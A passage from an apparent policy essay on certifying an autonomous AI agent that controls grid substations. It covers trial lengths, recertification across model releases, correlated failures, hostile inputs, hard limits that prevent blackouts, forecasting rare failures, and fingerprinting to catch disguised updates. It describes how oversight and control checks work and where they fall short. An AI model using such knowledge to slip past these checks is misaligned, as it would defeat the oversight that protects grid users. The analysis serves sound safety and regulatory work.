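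An agent with a true rate of one serious failure per 10 million tasks is ten times better than required, but it still has about a one in four chance of failing this trial by having a serious failure in the 3 million tasks. It would pass the longer trial, which allows one failure, 92% of the time. A regulator with a reliable way of finding failures should probably prefer the longer trial, since it rejects fewer good agents at the same standard of proof.

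An agent that only just meets the limit would pass and still make a harmful decision about every 100 days, which is not rare in everyday terms.

### Keeping up with new models

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. By June 2026 it had also released Opus 4.1, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, an average of one large model about every 11 weeks. Not all of these were major or public releases, but at that rate a 300-day trial would last through three or four of them and a 600-day trial through seven or eight. By the time an agent could act alone, its model would be well behind the best available.

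The company could shorten later trials by carrying over part of the old record. Zhao and colleagues' method for driverless cars gives a rough idea of how much. Suppose the evaluator was 90% confident, before any live tasks, that the first version was 100 times better than the limit. That version then completes 3 million tasks without a serious failure. The next table shows how many more clean tasks its successor needs to reach 95% confidence.

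| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further clean tasks | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0 | 0 |
| 95% | 240,000 | 24 |
| 90% | 950,000 | 95 |
| 80% | 1.76 million | 176 |

With 95% confidence in each update, the company could recertify well within the 11 weeks between releases, but at 90% recertification would take longer than that. These times double if reviewers notice only half of the failures. Whether the company can recertify in time therefore depends on how often updates make an agent worse, which is still unknown. A new large model is a much bigger change than a software patch, so 95% confidence would be hard to justify for a new model. Without good evidence about the update, the evaluator should require the full 300 days.

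The old version can keep working during the new one's trial, so the company can upgrade without losing its agent in the meantime. A power company may not need the newest model anyway. If the old version handles voltage well, the company gains little from a successor that is better at mathematics or writing.

### Copies share the same faults

All 500 substations would use the same model, so the same mistakes could occur at all of them. If an unusual pattern of demand causes the agent to make mistakes at one substation, it will probably do so at the others that day. In the extreme case, each day's conditions determine whether all the copies do well or all do badly. The 3 million tasks then amount to 300 trials, one per day, which are too few to rule out one bad day in 100.

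Doubts about independence can also limit confidence. Salako and Zhao calculate this limit for a nuclear reactor's protection system, which might be simple enough to contain no faults. If an assessor is 70% sure that it has none, but sees a 10% chance that failures cluster, no number of successful tests can raise confidence above about 87.5%. To reach 95%, that 10% would have to fall below about 3.7%. The problem is worse for an AI agent because nobody can believe it has no faults. As with driverless cars, a long record with no observed failures could eventually lower confidence, since the tasks might have been easy or the checks might have missed failures.

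The evaluator can partly address this problem by counting distinct situations as well as tasks, and by simulating storms and equipment faults that did not occur during the 300 days. The company can also limit the damage by letting the agent act on a new situation at only a few substations at first, just as airlines avoid having one mechanic work on both engines of a plane. None of these measures makes the tasks independent, so the calculation is only as reliable as the evaluator's judgement of how varied they were.

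### Attackers and catastrophes

A failure rate measured in ordinary work poorly predicts how a system will behave when someone chooses inputs to cause harm. An attacker who finds an input that works can use it at every substation. Levy and Perl leave attacks out of their certificate for AI, and Utah's pilot shows why an accident count cannot measure that risk. After about three months, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, but outside testers had found potential weaknesses under hostile use, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

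The certificate therefore needs separate security requirements. The agent should read only meter data and authenticated instructions, so that a stranger's email cannot reach it. Security professionals should attack every version, and the regulator should be able to withdraw permission the day someone finds a new method of attack. These measures reduce the danger, but nobody can calculate a failure rate for attacks, because attackers learn from each attempt.

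Counting also fails when a single event would be intolerable. The company would need 3 billion tasks, or about 820 years, to show that the agent causes a regional blackout no more than once in a billion tasks. It would instead have to make it impossible for the agent to cause a blackout, however badly the agent behaved. A simple device with no learned parts could limit how far and how fast the agent changes settings, and at how many substations at once.

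If such a device stopped 99 of every 100 harmful decisions, an agent that only just met the limit would cause actual harm about once in 27 years instead of once in 100 days. As with a crew's escape system, supporting the 99% figure would take 299 successful tests, here on varied harmful commands. Without limits that rule out a blackout, the regulator should keep the agent at the approval stage. Many agents may stay there. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) describes five levels of autonomy and predicts that most real uses will remain in the first three, where people still supervise the agent and can interrupt or reverse its actions.

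### Forecasting rare failures

Testers may be able to estimate the risk of some rare failures without waiting for them to happen. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so a question that has produced only safe answers may still have a small chance of producing a harmful one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Anthropic, measured this chance for each of a few hundred or thousand questions. The researchers fitted a line to how the risk rises across the ten most dangerous questions, then extended it to predict how risky the worst question in a much larger set would be.

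When Jones and colleagues used 900 questions to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That is impressive for events that had not yet happened, but too rough to decide whether the grid agent passes. If the true rate is one failure per 100,000 tasks, a forecast within a factor of ten could still put it at one per million. In one set of experiments, forecasts of the worst question's risk were too low about a third of the time. They also did not test what happens when the questions change or attackers adapt, and their forecasts never covered more than a thousandfold increase in scale. Going from 3,000 test tasks to 3 million would be at that limit.

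Newer methods measure how likely a model is to fail in one given situation. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes how to do this with a deliberately unsafe version of the model, which produces harmful answers more often. Testers sample its answers, then weight each one by how likely the original model was to give it. With 500 samples they can estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. If they simply counted failures in the original model's answers, they would need 30,000 samples without a failure to rule out a higher rate. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the original model. It keeps shifting sampling effort towards half-written answers that seem likely to end in a failure.

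Both methods require testers to define the failure in advance, and a probability for one situation does not show how often that situation will arise on the grid. For the grid agent, the methods would be most useful before the long count begins. If a forecast puts the failure rate above one per million, the company can fix the agent without waiting 300 days for the count. A good forecast could also add to the evaluator's initial confidence, as engine tests do for a rocket, but it should not replace live tasks until someone has checked such forecasts against real operating records.

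### Safety fixes and disguised changes

Suppose engineers find a dangerous fault on day 290. A strict freeze would give the company a reason to leave it unfixed for ten more days. The certificate should therefore let the company reduce the agent's permission at any time without losing the record, whether by switching the agent off, narrowing its limits or restoring an earlier certified version. Retraining the model may introduce new faults, so a retrained version should go back to the approval stage. Operators would then check its work from the first day, and the company could deploy the fix without waiting for the new count to finish.

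A fault that led to a harmful proposal must still count as a failure after the company repairs it. Otherwise companies could erase their failures, and every agent would eventually have a perfect record.

Developers would also have a reason to describe large changes as small ones. Anthropic's exemption for patches that use less than 5% of the earlier fine-tuning computation is sensible for a single patch, but 20 patches at 4% each would add up to 80%. If each had a 1% chance of making the agent worse, the chance that at least one did would be 18%. By the table above, that much doubt would require almost six months of new evidence. As with medical devices, the evaluator should compare each version with the last one that passed in full, and add up the doubt from every patch since then.

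The company should not decide what counts as a change. A program can calculate a short digital fingerprint of every file in the frozen configuration and attach it to each logged task. If the fingerprint changes, the count stops until the evaluator decides how much of the old record still applies. This works only if the power company runs its own copy of the model or has a supplier that lets the evaluator inspect its servers.
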